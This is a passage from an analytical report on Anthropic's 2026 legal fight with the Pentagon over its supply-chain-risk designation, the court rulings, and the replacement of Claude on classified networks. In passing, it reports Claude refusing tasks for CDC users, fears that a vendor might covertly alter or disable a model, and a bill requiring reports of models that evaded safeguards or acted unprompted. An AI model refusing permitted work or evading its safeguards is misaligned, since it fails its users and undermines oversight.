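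Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, defended the Pentagon's right to change suppliers. Neither side contested that right in court.

A former official said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, with one treating Anthropic as a danger to be removed and the other as a supplier too important to lose. The Pentagon could answer that an unreliable supplier is most dangerous when the Pentagon depends on it. That would justify looking for a replacement, but it does not explain why the government would force a product into its systems if it believed the maker might sabotage it.

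None of the four arguments supports the designation itself. Castro's comes closest, but a right to change suppliers does not justify calling the old one a security risk. The February 19 article leaned the other way, giving Michael most of the space, while Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment. Together, the two articles are fairly balanced on whether a vendor may set limits but one-sided on whether those limits make the vendor a security risk.

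*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, makes the missing argument that a vendor's power to withhold or alter critical technology "can create an operational risk even without an intent to sabotage". DefenseScoop could have looked for someone to make that case, though it may not have had many people to choose from. When the dispute reached the federal appeals court in Washington, outside groups filed fifteen briefs for Anthropic and one, the institute's, for the government.

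### Why there are two cases

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon invoked two laws. It challenged the Pentagon's use of § 3252, along with the orders by Trump and Hegseth, in the federal trial court in San Francisco. The second law was 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on the security of government technology. Only the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under that law, and they must be filed within 60 days.

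The two statutes also define the risk differently. Section 3252 refers to what "an adversary" may do, while § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Toh's argument from the word "adversary" therefore works only in the California case.

On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called her decision "a disgrace" with "dozens of factual errors". But on April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime. MeriTalk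 explained at the time that the rulings together barred Anthropic from Pentagon contracts but let it work for other agencies, and that defense contractors could use Claude for everything except their Pentagon work.

### The California ruling

Lin decided the case on August 27, 2026, almost entirely for Anthropic. She agreed with Toh's reading of § 3252, writing that the law is aimed at "covert acts or hacks", not at a company's public position on a contract. She also found no sign that the Pentagon had considered anything less intrusive. Hegseth was legally required to discuss the alternatives in his letters to Congress, but he did not discuss any.

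The Pentagon's reasons for the designation came from a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced it. Under the Pentagon's own rules, its undersecretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract.

In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government did not rebut this. It relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version, but Lin pointed out that many other technology vendors could do the same. She thought Anthropic differed from them in that it had asked questions and argued in public.

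The memo said the risk had increased when Anthropic began acting "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She also ruled that due process entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. In her view, the contradiction the former official had described and Michael's "very close" email showed that officials did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur.

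The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Lin ruled for the government on some points, including Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she accepted Castro's point, writing that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".

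### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, on September 25, the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, formed the majority. Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. Lin is a Biden appointee.

The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on facts that Lin considered minor. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users. The dispute over an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended". By this reasoning, Hansen's technical point helps the Pentagon, because limits are a greater risk to a customer that cannot remove them.

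The best-documented refusals, though, happened outside the military, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The refusals show that a model can fail a government user without anyone intending sabotage. They are weak evidence about the government version, which the Pentagon tests before use, and about two limits that existed only in writing.

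The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting tighter regulation of AI. Michael's memo offers some support for both courts' views. It says the risk rose first because of the contract terms and later because of the company's behavior in the press. The Pentagon might also have excluded a company that refused quietly, but the memo makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's public statements played no part.

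On due process, the appeals court found that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the exclusion and a fair chance to contest it afterwards. The 2018 act lets the Pentagon delay the notice when national security is urgently at stake. Anthropic had pointed out that the Pentagon was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

The D.C. Circuit's decision concerned a different law and a different order from Lin's, so it did not overturn hers. It left Anthropic excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain, regardless of the outcome in California. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that the government would probably fight her August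 ruling too.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. It argues that the majority's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That reading is the weakest part of the ruling, because if a supplier's openly stated limits can count as manipulating its product, the Pentagon could treat many ordinary contract disputes as security risks.

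The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

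## Replacing Claude on classified networks

While the courts considered whether the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic, the military still had to remove Claude from its classified systems. In February 2026, Claude was the only model from the four labs in use on those systems. It reached them through Palantir, whose Maven Smart System is the military's data and targeting software.

### Why Claude was hard to remove

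Claude was the first AI model the military approved for classified networks, and officials familiar with it said adoption was strong, according to a Reuters story carried by WDEZ. A replacement needed its own security approval and had to work inside software people were already using. Even the unclassified version of ChatGPT took from February to the end of August to reach GenAI.mil.

The war with Iran made the timing worse. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritize roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, though that total does not show how many began as suggestions from Claude. Anthropic's ban was on lethal autonomous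 warfare, so using Claude to draw up target lists for people to approve could be allowed.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose "important tools in the middle of major combat operations", and described talks about a "smooth transition" if the two sides could not agree, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Trump's six-month phase-out would have ended in late August. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

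Reuters' sources said the military kept using Claude after the blacklisting. One expert called this "the clearest signal" of how highly the Pentagon valued the tool. It may also just show that the military depended on it, since an army at war will keep using software it cannot replace in time.

### OpenAI's agreement and its limits

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks. The next day, it said in a statement that its contract had more safeguards than any other for classified AI work, including Anthropic's. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, it listed three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated systems, which were much the same as those it still cited in September.

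The first two sound like the limits that Anthropic had just lost its place for defending, but the contracts define them differently. Anthropic wanted explicit bans that would hold even if the government considered the use legal. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes", so its contract would permit surveillance or weapons that existing law and Pentagon policy allow, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*, written when neither contract was public in full.

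OpenAI's published wording on surveillance supports this reading. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", which ties the limit to existing legal powers. It also rules out domestic law enforcement, except where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the military's role in policing) and other laws permit it. A clause like this gives OpenAI a contractual right to object if the Pentagon breaks the law, but it does little to address Amodei's worry that the law itself has gaps.

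OpenAI may have tightened the terms afterwards. According to Scientific American, the company first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then hastily added surveillance guardrails after a backlash from its staff and the public. The first statement already listed a surveillance limit, so the change was presumably to the wording.

OpenAI's contract also reportedly excludes intelligence agencies' work under Title 50 of the US Code. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, wrote on social media that Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, had told him this. The work of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) generally falls under Title 50 (Fortune, 2026). Military operations generally fall under Title 10, but legal scholars questioned how far the two can still be separated. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune.

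OpenAI's better argument is about enforcement. It said it keeps control over safety through how it deploys its models, and that engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would work alongside the government. Anthropic's limits were only written terms. OpenAI's cleared staff could notice misuse that Anthropic would never have heard about. How much they could do about it is unknown, because the government blacked out the "System Oversight" section of the February 27 contract.

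This contract is in some tension with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, but the Pentagon signed with a company that advertised its own continuing control. A presidential memo in June narrowed that control for every vendor. It required them to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026).

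### What Google and xAI agreed to

Much less is known about the other two labs. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that in February the Pentagon was pressing all four labs to allow use of their models for "all lawful purposes", including weapons development, intelligence collection and battlefield operations. xAI reached a deal that month for the use of Grok in classified systems, which Warren (2026) mentioned in a July letter to Hegseth. News of Google's classified agreement came out in late April, days before the Pentagon confirmed it.

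The documents that The Intercept published in September did not include Google's or xAI's contract for classified work. The two labs may have kept limits of their own, but the only publicly known term is "lawful operational use", which the Pentagon announced for all its new suppliers.

Contracts like these are also getting harder to trace. The Trump administration has been phasing out anonymous access to the Federal Procurement Data System, the database where outsiders had found most military AI contracts, according to Poulson.

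### The May agreements with eight companies

On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. It added Oracle a few hours later. The companies were to deploy their technology on IL6 networks, which handle secret data, and on IL7 networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems.

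Not all eight companies were replacements for Claude. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle were included largely for their cloud infrastructure, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. Reflection, a startup that NVIDIA backs, had not publicly released a model. The change was also less sudden than Kane and Chaudhry made it look when they wrote that the number of frontier AI vendors on the most classified networks rose "from one to eight". OpenAI and SpaceX already had tools in military use, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026), and the new agreements extended them to everyday operations.

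DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) took most of its facts from the press release and a CNBC interview with Michael. Its most useful addition was noting that it was unclear whether all eight companies were fully authorized to work on classified networks or some were still in the process of getting authorization. The Pentagon did not answer DefenseScoop's questions that day. A spokesperson gave Breaking Defense a partial answer, saying that some companies were already on contract and others were still finalizing the details. Even so, Breaking Defense's article described the companies' AI as "now approved" for both levels. The announcements gave no payment amounts or dates when the models would be available.

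DefenseScoop also reminded readers that Claude had been alone on the classified side, through Palantir. (It called Anthropic one of the "original GenAI.mil partners", although Claude never joined that platform.)

DefenseScoop quoted Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who had previously worked on defense policy at the Pentagon. Kahn called the expansion "long overdue". She expected much of the benefit to come from dull work such as filling out rigid forms and formatting talking points. She also thought access to several models would help people learn, because they could compare answers and see that the systems differ. But she said the Pentagon had to train its staff to avoid automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much.

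Kahn also saw the phrase "lawful operational use" as an acknowledgment of public anxieties about military AI. That seems generous, since the phrase is close to the wording Anthropic had refused and a promise to obey the law adds no new requirement.

The announcement did not address testing, which Vincent had asked about in August 2025. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon added suppliers without adding the staff, infrastructure or legal capacity to evaluate their models. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy called for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release, and created a board that can waive testing rules not written into law. A slow process leaves troops with outdated models, but each new model can fail in new ways, and a month is a short time to find those failures in a model used for targeting.

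### Ninety percent

On September 10, Michael told reporters at a defense industry conference that "about 90%" of the move was complete. He said the Maven and Palantir work had switched "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent reported this for DefenseScoop on September 11. Constantin (2026) had published the 90% figure the day before in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, citing Bloomberg.

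Michael did not say what the 90 percent measured, which could be a share of systems, users or computing time. The remaining 10 percent may include whatever was hardest to replace. The end-of-September target was about a month later than the original six-month deadline.

Michael said the transition had "been great". He said troops using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". He gave no survey, test results or number of users, and did not say which version of Claude the troops had used, so they may have been comparing a new model with an old one. He also did not mention accuracy, and faster answers are useful in a war only if they are right. The one user in Vincent's article who compared Claude with government systems preferred Claude, though that official was talking about unclassified work.

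Michael was more persuasive about the Pentagon's dependence on a single model. He called it a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", since the one model might have been Gemini or another that had fallen behind its rivals. His point holds whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits, because the Pentagon had contracts with four labs from July 2025 and seven months later still had only one of them in classified work. But the argument supports adding suppliers and gives no reason to remove one. If the Pentagon was worried about falling behind the best models, it would want Anthropic's among its choices.

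### Whether the move was finished

The Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products by October 5, according to a BBC report cited in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) on the Korean news site iNews24. The Korean article says the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran about two months late because so many of its systems contained Claude. October 5 is only five weeks after the end of August, so either the delay is rounded up or some of the work was still going on.

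The NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, may be an exception. In May, Breaking Defense noted reports that the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos despite the ban. Mythos has significant cyber warfare capabilities and had not yet been publicly released. It is unclear whether the October cutoff ended the agency's use of it.

Anthropic and the Pentagon showed little sign of reconciling. Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist in early September, after remarks by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exposed differences within the administration. On October 8 DefenseScoop still described the relationship as "sharply fractured", and five days later Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case.

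### Congress and the undisclosed terms

In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Warren complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the May agreements beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full language of the contracts with all eight companies, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether any of the companies had received terms that the Pentagon refused to offer Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract language had changed since February 28.

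Warren wrote in her letter that the Pentagon regularly acquires commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information, and that no law prohibits it from using lethal autonomous weapons. A contract that allows every lawful use could therefore allow AI to analyze that data and control those weapons. The main restraint on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon can rewrite the directive, and Warren asked whether it planned to.

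Other questions covered the use of AI to select targets, the choice of Reflection, and what internal tests the Pentagon runs to compare the accuracy of different companies' models. An answer to the last question would have given Michael's claims about ChatGPT and Grok more support. Warren asked for a reply by July 20, and Hegseth does not appear to have replied publicly.

The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026, a bill from Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, is mainly about whether the labs can keep their models secure. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to write reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more.

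Those companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they protect their models and who has access to the weights. They would also have to report suspected sabotage or theft, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without being prompted. At least every 90 days, they would certify that the information was still accurate. They would have to report a national security incident, such as stolen weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. They would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model within seven days of finding the problem to be material. The bill also calls for voluntary guidance for the contractors.

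The 2025 contracts easily pass the bill's $100 million threshold if it applies to their ceilings, but fall far short if it applies to the money committed at signing.

The reports on model behavior would give the Pentagon some of what Shanahan and Khlaaf wanted in 2025, though the companies would still be reporting on themselves. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks emphasized insider threats and foreign theft. The reporting duties fit Banks's emphasis better. They would not require the Pentagon to publish its contracts or disclose which uses it had agreed to rule out.

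The bill was still a proposal when Vincent wrote about it on October 8. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
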